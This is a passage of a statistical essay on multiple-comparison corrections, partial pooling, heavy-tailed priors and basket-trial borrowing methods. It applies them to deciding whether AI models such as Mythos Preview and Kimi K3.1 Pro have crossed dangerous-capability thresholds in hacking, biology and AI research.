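Staff ran the same programme at all eight sites in the infant health study, so results from seven sites are informative about the eighth. Gelman and colleagues treat the eight true effects as draws from one distribution. This requires exchangeability, which means having no prior reason to expect one effect to be larger than another. They admit that this assumption can fail. For example, they would not treat the 120 combinations of two sexes, four racial groups, three treatments and five outcomes as exchangeable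 groups.

They reply that classical corrections also treat all comparisons alike. This is only partly convincing. Bonferroni gives every test the same share of the error rate, but its guarantee holds however different the tests are. A multilevel model assumes the tests are similar and moves the estimates themselves on that basis, so the estimates can be badly wrong if the assumption is false. The next section discusses which AI tests are similar enough.

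The common distribution also bears on how to decide which tests count as one set, a question that classical corrections leave open. *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing* (Sjölander and Vansteelandt, 2019) illustrates the problem with a Swedish study of whether changes in grandparents' food supply affected their grandchildren's deaths from heart disease. The researchers split the sample into eight groups by type of grandparent and sex of the grandchild. One group had a significant result (p = 0.04), and this finding became the study's title. The statistician Olle Häggström objected and applied a Bonferroni correction for 24 tests: the eight main ones and 16 from a secondary analysis.

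Sjölander and Vansteelandt point out that by this logic a researcher could make any main result non-significant by adding enough secondary tests. Likewise, if a developer added 90 irrelevant capability tests to the ten in the running example, the Bonferroni pass mark would rise from 62.9% to 66.5%. A model with a true ability of 62% on one test would then have an 81% chance of scoring below the pass mark on that test, up from 57%.

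Sjölander and Vansteelandt's Bayesian rule is to adjust one test for another only if the two are associated, either because the hypotheses are related or because the data are. The joint posterior makes the adjustment automatically. For the Swedish study, they would ask how likely it is that an effect exists in only one of the eight groups. The less likely this is, the more the seven non-significant results count against the significant one. If the tests are unrelated in both respects, the other results are irrelevant, even if a researcher ran 20 tests and reported only the most striking result. Because a joint prior is hard to specify, they suggest calculating ordinary p-values and adjusting informally, by judgment.

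When two tests share a source of error, a higher score on one can lower the estimate of a model's ability on the other. Suppose a developer expects an AI model to have an ability of 45% on each of two tests, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and considers the two abilities unrelated. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because the tests share software. The model scores 55% on the first test. If it scores 45% on the second, the estimate for the first ability is 53.2%. If it scores 65% on the second, the estimate for the first falls to 50.6%, because the high second score suggests that an error in the software raised both scores.

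In *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, Greenland and Hofman (2019) argued that a study's purpose determines which tests belong together in both classical and Bayesian statistics. They rejected the claim that classical statistics gives no guidance on this. They also considered informal adjustment unwise when a study has many related effects, because a hierarchical model can use the relationships to make the estimates more accurate.

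Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019) showed in *Authors' reply to 'Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs'* that a hierarchical model may make no adjustment at all. Their example is a study of twelve foods and breast cancer, in which the model pulls together the effects of foods that share nutrients. If each food contained only one nutrient, found in no other food, the estimates would not move. They consider this correct, since there would be no reason to expect the foods to have similar effects. But the family-wise error rate would be as high as with no correction. For ten unrelated capability tests, it could still be 40%. A developer therefore can't rely on pooling to limit that rate.

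### 3. Shrinkage removes most spurious comparisons

Gelman and colleagues' main evidence is a simulation based on the eight coaching experiments. In each of 1,000 rounds, they drew eight true effects from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, then added noise using the schools' real standard errors of 9 to 18 points. They compared all 28 pairs of schools with and without a multilevel model, and counted a difference as significant if it was more than 1.96 times its standard error. They then repeated the simulation with a standard deviation of 10 points for the true effects.

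The simulation did not include a classical correction. The Bonferroni rows below come from a direct calculation that uses the same spreads and standard errors and raises the significance threshold to 3.12 standard errors for 28 comparisons.

| Spread of true effects | Method | Significant comparisons | Of these, right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | No correction | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Multilevel model | 0.5% | 89% |
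| 5 points | Bonferroni (calculated) | 0.4% | 90% |
| 10 points | No correction | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Multilevel model | 3% | 96% |
| 10 points | Bonferroni (calculated) | 1.6% | 98% |

With small effects, at least one comparison was significant in 47% of the rounds without a correction and in 5% with the multilevel model. So the model removed most spurious comparisons. It did this with flat priors on the mean and spread, which added no information.

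It also removed about nine in ten of the correct claims. With small effects, pooling gives almost the same results as Bonferroni, although Gelman and colleagues write early in the paper that pooling does not reduce the power to detect true differences in the way that many traditional methods do. With larger effects, the multilevel model makes about twice as many claims as Bonferroni, and nearly all of them are correct. It makes more claims because it estimates the spread of the true effects and shrinks the differences less when that spread is large, whereas Bonferroni's threshold depends only on the number of comparisons.

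The 63% seems too low for the simulation described. With those spreads and standard errors, a difference that is significant without correction should have the right sign about 80% of the time, and about 93% with the larger effects. If the uncorrected figures are wrong, the multilevel ones may be too, but pooling probably improves sign accuracy by less than the table suggests.

American states have large true differences in maths scores. Gelman and colleagues compared every pair of states, and their multilevel model found more differences than the official method, which controls the false discovery rate. The model hardly shrank the estimates because the noise was so small relative to the true differences. However, part of the increase came from a looser rule, which counted a difference if at least 95% of posterior simulations agreed on its sign. This corresponds to a threshold of about 1.64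 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

### A larger test by ecologists

Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, checked whether pooling keeps the family-wise error rate at 0.05. They simulated 2,016 scenarios with 100 datasets each. The scenarios had 5, 10 or 20 groups, a maximum group size between 3 and 1,000 observations, and group averages that varied 0.1, 1 or 10 times as much as individual observations within a group. In many scenarios, some groups had fewer observations than others. They gave some pairs of groups exactly the same true average so they could count false rejections.

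The family-wise error rate was above 0.05 in about 73% of the scenarios, although it was never higher than without pooling. The error rate for single comparisons was above 0.05 in about 60%. The 73% is partly due to the choice of scenarios, because many had large samples or widely spread groups, where a multilevel model barely pools. With twenty groups, eight pairs were tied, so the chance of at least one false rejection without pooling would be 34% if the pairs were independent.

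The amount of pooling was the best predictor of the error rate. To measure it, Ogle and colleagues fitted three statistical models to each dataset and estimated each one's effective number of parameters, which describes how freely the model can adapt to the data. Ten separate averages count as roughly ten parameters, one common average counts as one, and partial pooling gives a number in between. Their index is

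(p_none − p_partial)/(p_none − p_complete),

where each p is the effective number of parameters with that kind of pooling. The index is 0 with no pooling and 1 with complete pooling. In the two-level normal model with known spreads, it equals 1 − w, where w is the share of a score's distance from the average that survives pooling.

The family-wise error rate fell to 0.05 at an index of about 0.5 for five groups of equal size, and about 0.65 for twenty groups of unequal size. Ogle and colleagues suggest 0.65 as a rough guide for up to twenty groups. In the normal model, an index of 0.5 means that the true values vary as much as the noise, and 0.65 means that they vary about 0.73 times as much. Pooling therefore controls the family-wise rate only when real differences are fairly small compared with the noise. The ten invented capability tests have an index of 0.63, just below the suggested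 0.65.

Ogle and colleagues also simulated data based on four real analyses. The largest compared 49 plant species on four measures, for a total of 4,704 comparisons. Its error rate for single comparisons was below 0.05, but its family-wise error rate was high, as expected with so many comparisons.

### Whether that test is fair

Someone who accepts Gelman and colleagues' first premise can object to the exact ties. A multilevel model with normally distributed true values gives an exact tie zero probability, so Ogle and colleagues counted errors in a situation that the model rules out. Sign errors also can't occur between two equal groups, because their true difference has no sign.

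A more basic disagreement is about what to average over. *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) explains that Bayesian error rates are averages over both the prior and the data. If the prior and the data model are both correct, claims given at least 95% posterior probability are wrong at most 5% of the time, whichever of them the researcher selects. The family-wise error rate instead holds the true values fixed, so a method can have a low Bayesian error rate and a high family-wise error rate.

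Greenland and Hofman want methods that pass both checks, and they think hierarchical models usually can. For example, Chang and Berger (2021) found in *Comparison of Bayesian and Frequentist Multiplicity Correction for Testing Mutually Exclusive Hypotheses* that the Bayesian method controlled classical error rates without losing power when the test results were strongly dependent. But their hypotheses were mutually exclusive, and an AI model can cross several capability thresholds at once.

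Ogle and colleagues' test shows that pooling does not guarantee a family-wise error rate, but it is weak evidence against the claim that pooled estimates are reliable on average. The objection that exact ties are unrealistic does not apply to capability thresholds, because models commonly have abilities below a threshold. A developer judging a particular AI model may also reasonably ask how often the method would raise a false alarm for a model with those abilities. Neither simulation measured this, because both compared groups with each other.

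### 4. No separate correction is needed

The argument that pooling makes corrections unnecessary because it reduces spurious comparisons is strongest for differences between groups. Pooling always makes these differences look less certain, because the common mean cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from another. The mean does not cancel when a tester compares one estimate with a fixed threshold, so pooling may not make that result look less certain.

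Suppose the noise σ_y and the between-test spread σ_θ are both 1, the group's mean is 2.5 and the line is at 2. One test gives an estimate of 1.5. Without pooling, the posterior is centred on 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so the probability that the true value is above the line is 31%. Pooling moves the estimate halfway to the group's mean, to 2.0, which is on the line, so the probability rises to 50%. A higher mean or a smaller between-test spread would raise the probability further, so pooling can increase the number of tests declared above the line.

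In general, if c is the line and μ is the group's mean, the pooled estimate is this many posterior standard deviations above the line:

√w · (y − c)/σ_y + (1 − w)(μ − c)/(σ_y√w)

The first term is the ordinary z-score multiplied by √w, the same reduction that applies to differences between tests. The second term depends on whether the group's mean is above or below the threshold. If the mean is far enough above it, the second term outweighs the reduction and the tester becomes more confident that the threshold has been crossed.

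The table shows the effect in the running example, where the line is at 50%, the standard error is 5 points and the between-test spread is 3.8 points. The tester declares a crossing when its posterior probability is at least 95%, and treats the group's average and spread as known.

| Method | Pass mark | Chance of a false alarm if the ability is just below 50% | Chance of a miss if the ability is 62% |
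|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.2% | 5% | 23% |
| Bonferroni, ten tests | 62.9% | 0.5% | 57% |
| Pooling, group average 45% | 72.3% | almost 0 | 98% |
| Pooling, group average 50% | 63.6% | 0.3% | 63% |
| Pooling, group average 55% | 54.9% | 16% | 8% |
| Pooling, group average 60% | 46.2% | 77% | 0.1% |

When the group's average falls on the line, pooling is about as strict as Bonferroni. When the average is 5 points above it, pooling is more lenient than no correction at all. The ten invented results average 56.5%, which gives a pass mark of 52.3%. Seven pass with pooling, compared with five without a correction and one under Bonferroni.

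The 16% chance of a false alarm applies only to a model whose ability on that test is just below the line. With a group average of 55%, only about 9% of abilities are below the line. If the prior is right, fewer than 5% of the declared crossings are wrong. When the average is 45%, an ability of 62% would be extremely rare, which is why the method nearly always misses it. A developer looking for such an exception should not accept this prior without good evidence.

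Gelman and colleagues make some comparisons with a fixed line themselves, testing each site's effect against zero. In the programme for premature infants, the Bonferroni correction cut the number of significant sites from seven to five. When they analysed lighter and heavier babies separately, four of the eight Bonferroni intervals they discuss included zero, and the other four nearly did. None of the multilevel model's intervals came near zero, because the average effect was well above zero and pooling pulled the uncertain sites' estimates towards it. They present this as greater precision, which it is if the sites are similar, but pooling here does not make claims more cautious, as a correction would.

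### Where Bayesian control comes from

A Bayesian analysis does not deal with multiple comparisons unless it uses partial pooling. Suppose an AI model's abilities on ten tests are all exactly on the line. The highest of its ten scores will be about 57.7% on average. A tester who used a separate flat prior for each test would give the ability behind that score a 94% probability of being above the line. Gelman told a reader in a blog discussion of the paper that without partial pooling "you do have to worry about these things".

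Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, worked out where the protection comes from when a researcher chooses which of m possible predictors belong in a regression. Bayesian methods favour simpler explanations because a complex one spreads its predictions over more possible data. They call this the Ockham's-razor effect, and show that it does not control false positives as the number of candidates grows, because the comparison between two particular regressions stays the same however many other predictors the researcher considers.

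The control for multiple comparisons comes from the prior probabilities. If each predictor has a fixed prior probability of 1/2 of mattering, there is no control, because the results for one predictor can't change the prior for another. If the researcher instead treats that probability as an unknown p and estimates it from all the predictors, finding many that show no effect lowers p, and the remaining predictors need stronger evidence.

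The same reasoning works for thresholds. Suppose each of ten thresholds has the same unknown probability p of having been crossed, and every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The prior probability of a particular pattern with k crossings is then

1/(11 × C(10, k)),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k thresholds out of ten. The pattern with no crossings has a probability of 1/11. A pattern in which only Hacking A has been crossed has a probability of 1/110. If the model is below the other nine thresholds, the prior odds are therefore ten to one against a crossing in Hacking A. With 30 thresholds they would be 30 to one against, and with 60 they would be 60 to one.

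The penalty becomes a bonus when the model has crossed most thresholds. If it is above the other nine, the odds are ten to one in favour of a crossing in Hacking A. Scott and Berger call this a "multiplicity advantage". It has the same cause as the low pass marks in the table above. The tester learns from the other tests, and their results can either raise or lower the odds of a crossing.

Scott and Berger demonstrated the penalty on simulated data with ten real predictors and a growing number of noise predictors. With 1, 10, 40 and 90 noise predictors, the analysis that fixed the probability p at 1/2 wrongly selected 0, 2, 5 and 10 of them, while the analysis that estimated p wrongly selected 0, 1, 0 and 0. Estimating p also reduced power, as a classical correction does. The probability that one moderately strong real predictor mattered fell from 91% with one noise predictor to 34% with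 90.

They also found a danger in empirical Bayes, which replaces p with its single most likely value. If the data fit "no predictors matter" even slightly better than any other option, that value is exactly zero, and the analysis assigns a probability of 100% to no predictor mattering. It can also assign 100% to every predictor mattering. A tester with ten thresholds could then report that all ten were certainly crossed, on evidence that only slightly favoured this pattern over the next best. Full Bayes avoids this because it averages over the possible values of p.

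### The prior that Bonferroni implies

The Bonferroni correction also has a Bayesian interpretation. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on the Bonferroni Adjustment* (Westfall, Johnson and Utts, 1997), it corresponds to a prior in which the probability that all the null hypotheses are true is fixed, say at 0.5, regardless of the number of hypotheses.

To see what this means for capability tests, suppose the tests are independent and each has the same prior probability q of an ability below the line. With K tests, all the abilities are below their lines with probability q^K. Setting this to 0.5 gives

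q = 0.5^(1/K).

| Number of tests | Prior probability that a given threshold has been crossed | Prior odds against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 6.7% | 14 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.4% | 28 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 144 to 1 |

For large K, the prior odds of a crossing are close to 0.69/K. Doubling the number of tests halves these odds, so the evidence on each test must be twice as strong to reach the same posterior probability. Bonferroni similarly divides the permitted p-value by K. The match is approximate because a p-value does not directly measure how far the evidence shifts the odds.

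This prior is reasonable for a broad search in which a researcher expects to find one effect or none, and tries more candidates only because each is less promising. It is strange for a fixed list of AI capability tests. Expanding the list from ten tests to twenty lowers the prior probability of a crossing in Hacking A from 6.7% to 3.4%, although the AI model has not changed. If the priors for the individual abilities are well calibrated, Westfall and colleagues' approach requires no further adjustment for the number of tests.

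Greenland and Hofman recommend this kind of reverse calculation for any classical method. The analyst finds the prior that would justify the method's results, then asks whether anyone believes it. They think Bonferroni fails in most applications and suits only cases where real effects are very unlikely and false positives do far more harm than missed effects. For dangerous capabilities, missed effects may well do more harm than false positives, which a later section covers.

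However, rejecting Bonferroni's implied prior does not show that a multilevel model's prior is right. Bonferroni's family-wise guarantee holds even if its implied prior is wrong, as long as each p-value is valid. Pooling gives up that guarantee but produces estimates that are more accurate on average when its assumptions are right. A developer who has promised to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, whatever the AI model's abilities, therefore still needs a classical correction or a decision rule checked by simulation. Calculating the probability that a particular threshold has been crossed does require a prior, and Bonferroni's is usually a poor one.

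### Comparisons that nobody lists

Both methods also depend on knowing which comparisons the researcher could have made. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argued that a researcher can have a multiple-comparisons problem after running only one analysis, because the researcher may choose its details after seeing the data and would have chosen others if the data had been different. Gelman (2014) noted in *In one of life’s horrible ironies, I wrote a paper* that he had written a paper on why people usually needn't worry about multiple comparisons and now spent a lot of time worrying about them.

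The two positions are compatible, because the 2012 argument covers only the comparisons that the researcher includes in a multilevel model, not unreported versions of a test that the researcher could have chosen instead. On OpenAI's biology test of unwritten laboratory know-how, for example, Astra was below the line if refusals counted as failures and above it if they counted as successes. If a tester chose between these rules after seeing both scores, a multilevel model of the ten reported results would not correct for that choice. The tester could avoid the problem by fixing the rule in advance or by reporting the results under both rules.

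## Which tests may share a prior

The argument's second premise, that the true values come from one distribution, assumes that the tests are exchangeable, meaning the tester has no prior reason to expect a higher true value on one test than on another. Formally, relabelling the tests does not change the tester's joint prior for the true values. For example, true values of 60% on test A and 40% on test B must be as likely as the reverse.

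### Independence and similarity

Exchangeable abilities are usually not independent, and pooling would be useless if they were. In the two-level normal model, the abilities would be independent if the tester knew the common mean μ. Because μ is unknown, a high score on one test raises the estimate of μ and therefore of every other ability. If the prior for μ has a standard deviation of 6 points and the between-test spread σ_θ is 8 points, any two abilities have a prior correlation of 36/(36 + 64) = 0.36.

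Abilities can be exchangeable even if they differ widely. If a tester knows that one of ten abilities is far above the rest but has no idea which, the ten are exchangeable. Two tests are not exchangeable if the tester knows that one is half a point easier than the other, although pooling them would do little harm.

Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that any exchangeable sequence that could go on forever behaves like independent draws from some unknown distribution. The theorem justifies using a common prior. Treating that distribution as normal is an extra assumption, and it causes much of the trouble described below.

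### Hacking, biology and AI research

Raw scores on capability tests are not exchangeable, because test designers choose how hard each test is. For example, anyone would expect Astra to score lower on OpenAI's Critical-level biology tests than on its High-level ones. It is better to pool how far a model's score is above or below the score expected from its release date and general ability, measured in standard deviations across past models. An outsider may have no reason to expect a larger deviation in hacking than in biology, but the developer often does, because it knows what it trained the model on.

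Gelman and colleagues consider a common prior natural for the eight sites of the infant programme because each site's effect estimates the same phenomenon. They say the same of several measures of one trait, such as educational achievement, and of one trait measured repeatedly. They warn that a suitable model may take more effort for outcomes "across several disparate domains". By this standard, four tests of writing exploits (working attacks on known software flaws) could share a prior, but tests of hacking, biology and AI research look more like the disparate domains. Public benchmarks are correlated enough to suggest that some pooling across these three domains would help, although the correlations between them are unknown.

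Their example has 120 groups, one for each combination of sex, race, treatment and outcome. Each group differs from ten of the others in only one respect and from 24 in all four. A single common prior doesn't account for this structure and treats all the groups as equally relevant to each other. A developer would get the same structure by crossing two sets of tools, three domains, four difficulty levels and five releases.

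The usual solution is to give each factor its own set of terms, with its own spread. Large problems have more data for estimating these spreads, but a factor with only two levels will never have enough. Simply adding the terms together can also hide exceptions. In an analysis of eight cognitive tests at eight sites, the sites showed similar patterns on every test. Gelman and colleagues attribute this similarity to an assumption in their analysis, which extra terms for combinations of site and test could relax. Without such terms, a developer could overlook a model that is exceptional only at hard hacking tasks with a particular set of tools.

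### An outlier that pooling hides

Suppose nine tests read 0 and the tenth reads 3, on a scale where the noise σ_y is 1 and the capability threshold is 2. With a flat prior, the tenth result alone gives an 84% probability that the model is above the threshold.

The ten scores average 0.3. If they happen to equal the true abilities, those abilities have a variance of 0.9. Suppose the tester somehow knows this and sets σ_θ² to 0.9. The tenth score then keeps 0.9/(0.9 + 1) = 47% of its distance from the average, and the estimate is

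0.3 + 0.47 × 2.7 = 1.58.

The posterior standard deviation is 0.69, so the probability of exceeding the threshold is only 27%.

A tester who has to estimate the spread does worse. The ten scores have a variance of 0.9, less than the noise variance of 1. Subtracting the noise variance gives a negative number, so the estimate of σ_θ² is zero, pooling is complete and the tenth estimate falls to 0.3. Full Bayes with flat priors on μ and σ_θ gives a tenth estimate of 0.9 and a probability of about 11%.

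Nine real scores would not be identical. If they scattered as much as their noise implies, the subtraction would give 0.9 on average, and zero only about one time in ten. But the problem remains even with the correct variance. Suppose the tester acts whenever a crossing is more likely than not. Without pooling, the tester needs a score of 2 to act, and a model with a true ability of 3 scores below that 16% of the time. With pooling, if σ_θ² is 0.9 and the average is 0.3, the tester needs a score of 3.9, and the same model scores below that 81% of the time.

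The tester in this example had no prior reason to single out the tenth test, so exchangeability holds, but the assumption of a normal distribution does not. Under a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.9, an ability of 3 or more has a probability of about 1 in 450, so the statistical model treats over half of the tenth test's lead as luck.

This result would not count as a crossing under a classical test either, since 3 is only one standard error above the threshold. But most testers would collect more data after seeing a probability of 84%, and not after seeing an estimate of 0.3. If the tenth test had four times as many tasks and the result were still 3, its noise would be 0.5 and the pooled probability would rise from 27% to 82%.

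### A sudden jump in hacking

Claude Mythos Preview may be a real outlier. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations in April 2026 so they could secure their software. On Epoch AI's hacking index, the model was an estimated seven months or so ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was an estimated three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The interval for Mythos Preview implies a standard error of roughly three months. Assuming that models' true positions vary around the trend with a standard deviation of three months, pooling the result towards the trend would halve the estimated lead to 3.5 months.

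Whether to pool across domains depends on whether the model's hacking improved more than its other abilities, and the evidence on this is disputed. According to *Claude Mythos #3*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, the writer Ramez Naam calculated that Mythos beat Anthropic's own trend in general capability but not the trend for all developers. If Naam is right, hacking probably improved more than general capability did. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that Naam's analysis is meaningful. If general capability also jumped, hacking may have kept its usual relationship to it.

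There is better evidence that different hacking abilities improved by different amounts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found continued improvement on capture-the-flag puzzles, where a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden text, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Part of the difference may arise because some tests were already too easy. A model near the maximum score on a set of puzzles can't improve much on it, and pooling that small gain with the gains on the simulations would lower the estimated improvement on multi-step attacks.

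Epoch also separates exploiting software flaws from finding them. The jump was clear for exploiting flaws but less clear for finding them. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 baseline in May, but spending on the search also rose, including up to $100 million in free usage from Anthropic. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So even a prior shared only by hacking tests could be too broad for Mythos Preview.

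### A training choice that lowered one ability

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a clearer case because its developer, the Chinese lab Moonshot, compared versions with and without a change in training. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of the released version, which anyone can download. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of tasks on the lab's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%.

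Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security data from two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. The test covered recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code the model chose.

The cuts to the security data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, so a training choice can shift hacking ability. But they undid only 9.5 points of a 57-point gain over K3, or about a quarter of the gain on the logit scale, which allows for the ceiling at 100%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports gains over K3 in every domain, so most of the improvement in hacking seems to have come with general progress, which supports pooling as much as the effect of the cuts undermines it.

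Maier gives no matching pair of scores for coding or biology. If the cuts also lowered those scores, the abilities may have moved together. Comparing two versions on one test also can't show how much another lab's data choices would matter.

The two cases need different remedies. Moonshot knew about its cuts before it ran the test and had a reason to expect a lower hacking score, so for Moonshot the tests were not exchangeable. An outside tester had no such reason to expect a seven-month jump from Mythos Preview, so for that tester the tests could still have been exchangeable. The danger there was a prior that gave too little probability to outliers.

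### Predictors and separate averages

If a tester knows in advance about something that distinguishes the tests, they can add it to the statistical model as a predictor. The prior for test j becomes N(a + b·x_j, σ_θ²), where x_j might be the amount of relevant training data. Each estimate then moves towards its own predicted value instead of the common mean. Suppose a predictor had put the expected ability on the tenth test at 2 in the example with nine zeros. With σ_θ² still at 0.9, the estimate would be 2.47 and the probability of a crossing would be 75%.

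The drawback is that the tester has to estimate b. The tester can't do this reliably from ten results on one AI model, so they need past models with known training differences. Moonshot has one such comparison. A tester who picks the predictor after seeing the scores can also explain away almost any result.

Separate domain averages are suitable when a jump affects a whole domain. Gelman and colleagues gave lighter and heavier babies separate distributions of effects because they had reason to think the two groups would respond differently. Suppose the results are 3 on each of four hacking tests and 0 on each of six other tests, with the same noise and threshold as before. With one common distribution, each hacking ability is estimated at 2.25 and has a little over a 60% chance of exceeding the threshold. With a separate hacking average, the estimate is 3 and the chance is about 98%.

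A separate average for each domain helps much less if only one of the four hacking tests jumps, which is closer to the pattern in Mythos Preview. It also leaves each domain with three or four results for estimating both an average and a spread, and it discards any information the hacking results carry about biology.

### Heavy tails and opting out

When a tester expects an outlier but doesn't know on which test, they can change the shape of the prior. Suppose the tester has concluded from the nine low scores that most abilities are centred on 0 with a spread of about 0.5. The table shows how different priors would then adjust the tenth score of 3. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve in the middle but has much heavier tails. The mixtures give the tenth test some chance of having its own prior, a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3.

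| Prior for the tenth ability | Estimate | Probability above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat (no pooling) | 3.0 | 84% |
| Normal, spread 0.5 | 0.6 | below 0.1% |
| Cauchy, scale 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Mixture, 50% chance of own prior | 2.5 | 69% |
| Mixture, 10% chance of own prior | 1.6 | 37% |
| Mixture, 1% chance of own prior | 0.8 | 6% |

A normal prior pulls a score harder the further it is from the prior's center, whereas the pull of a Cauchy prior fades at large distances. The normal prior in the table would reduce a score of 10 to 2, and the Cauchy prior only to about 9.8. In their example of whether attractive parents have more daughters, Gelman and colleagues recommend a prior with heavy tails, to allow for a larger effect than past studies suggest.

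A heavy-tailed prior also allows more false alarms than a normal prior. If all ten abilities are 0 and the tester acts when the probability of a crossing is at least 50%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 21% without pooling, 1.3% with the Cauchy prior and practically zero with the normal prior. The tester has to choose how heavy the tails are, because ten results contain little information about rare extremes.

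The mixtures follow a method called EXNEX, short for exchangeability–nonexchangeability. *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing* explains that each group's true value comes from the common distribution with probability π_j and from its own separate prior with probability 1 − π_j. The data then update these probabilities. In the example, a score of 3 is about eight times as likely under the test's own prior as under the common one. If π is 0.5, the probability that the tenth test follows its own prior therefore rises from 50% to 89%.

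Making it easy for a test to leave the pool weakens pooling for ordinary scores, where pooling is useful. With π at 0.5, an ordinary score of 1 gives an estimate of 0.43 instead of 0.2. With π at 0.99, ordinary scores are pooled almost fully, but the tester nearly always dismisses the outlier.

### Evidence from cancer trials

Medical statisticians have tested these remedies on basket trials, which try one drug on several types of tumour that share a mutation. There is a strong case for pooling, which these statisticians call "borrowing", because each type has few patients. A response rate corresponds to an ability, and the rate that the drug must beat corresponds to a capability threshold. A false alarm means declaring that the drug works in a type that does not respond. Statisticians in this field often use "exchangeable" loosely to mean that tumour types respond similarly.

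Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, simulated trials with five tumour types and 13 patients per type. The drug had to beat a response rate of 15%, and in the types where it worked, 45% of patients responded. They set each method's cut-off to give a 10% false-alarm rate per type when the drug worked in none of the five. They ran 10,000 simulations for each pattern of responding types.

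In a second study, they drew new response rates at random in each of 20,000 simulations, either between 0% and 15% or between 35% and 50%. The first column of results comes from the fixed scenarios in which the drug worked fully in one to four types, and the other columns come from the random rates.

| Method | False alarms per type, fixed scenarios | False alarms per type, random rates | Responding types found | All five decisions correct |
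|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis | about 10% | 2.3% | 81.5% | 57.6% |
| Normal multilevel model | 16.9% to 42.1% | 5.0% | 87.5% | 63.1% |
| EXNEX, π = 0.5 | 11.8% to 16.1% | 3.2% | 86.0% | 63.6% |

Borrowing led to more correct decisions on average, as Gelman and colleagues' argument implies. But for tumour types that did not respond, it raised the false-alarm rate to as much as four times the intended level. EXNEX kept most of the gain while avoiding most of the extra false alarms. Its protection was weaker when the types had unequal numbers of patients, as they usually do. In one such scenario, with four responding types, its false-alarm rate reached 27.6%.

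The simulations also showed that pooling can hide an outlier. When the drug worked only in the smallest type, which had seven patients, the multilevel model detected the effect in 63.7% of simulations, compared with 68.7% to 70.2% for the other methods. Pooling has the same weakness in a capability evaluation with only one short test of a dangerous skill.

The real trial behind the simulations gave the drug vemurafenib to 63 patients. None of the ten with colorectal cancer responded. Analysing these ten separately gives a 0.8% probability that their true response rate exceeds 15%. The multilevel model raises this to 25.9%, and EXNEX to 11.3%. Neither figure would lead anyone to approve the drug, but the increase comes entirely from patients with other cancers. EXNEX was also poor at identifying colorectal cancer as the exception. The probability that a cancer type belonged to the common distribution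 started at 50% for all five types, stayed there for colorectal cancer, and fell to between 36% and 42% for the other four.

Daniells and colleagues proposed a version that first excludes any type whose observed response rate is too far from every other type's. In its strictest form, with equal numbers of patients, the false alarm rate was at most 11.2%. But when the drug worked in all five types, this version detected the effect in 89.8% of them, compared with 92.2% for ordinary EXNEX and 88.0% for separate analyses, so it lost more than half of the gain from borrowing.

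A mixture can also share information about some outcomes but not others. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* lets tumour types share information about a drug's side effects but not its benefits, or the reverse, and finds that this increases power when only one of the two is similar across types. For capability tests, this would mean letting a model's puzzle-solving skill follow the trend while its skill at multi-step attacks does not.

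### Strict error control leaves no free gain

These drawbacks have a mathematical cause. Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, proved that borrowing from existing data can't increase power if the trial must keep its ordinary false-alarm rate. The proof applies when a uniformly most powerful test exists, meaning that no other test with the same false-alarm rate has more power at any true value. This includes simple one-sided tests of a score against a threshold.

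Their example is a drug trial with 40 children, in which the drug must beat a response rate of 20%. To keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, the trial must require at least 13 children to respond, which gives an actual rate of 4.3%. Now suppose the researchers borrow from an earlier trial in adults. The adult results are fixed, so the decision still depends only on how many children respond, and favourable adult results lower the number required. Requiring only 12 would make the trial more sensitive but raise the false-alarm rate to 8.8%. To get back under 5%, the researchers must require 13 again, which cancels the effect of the borrowing. The same is true of methods that borrow less when the children's results differ from the adults', because their decisions also depend only on how many children respond.

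The same applies to a developer that tests a new AI model once and pools the score with fixed results from past models. If the developer promises a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for a model exactly at the threshold, the past results can't reduce misses.

Ten tests run together are different because, for each test, the other nine results are random too, as in a basket trial. Sauer, Ritz and Kieser (2026) show in *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* that no uniformly most powerful test exists in that case. Borrowing can add power in some scenarios, but no design is best in all of them. The paper tunes one borrowing method for twelve goals. In an example with three tumour types, some goals led to broad borrowing, but two led to none. Those two rewarded finding at least one responding type and penalised any false alarm, averaged over the scenarios. Sauer and colleagues cite a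 recent review that found only twelve trials with this kind of borrowing between their arms.

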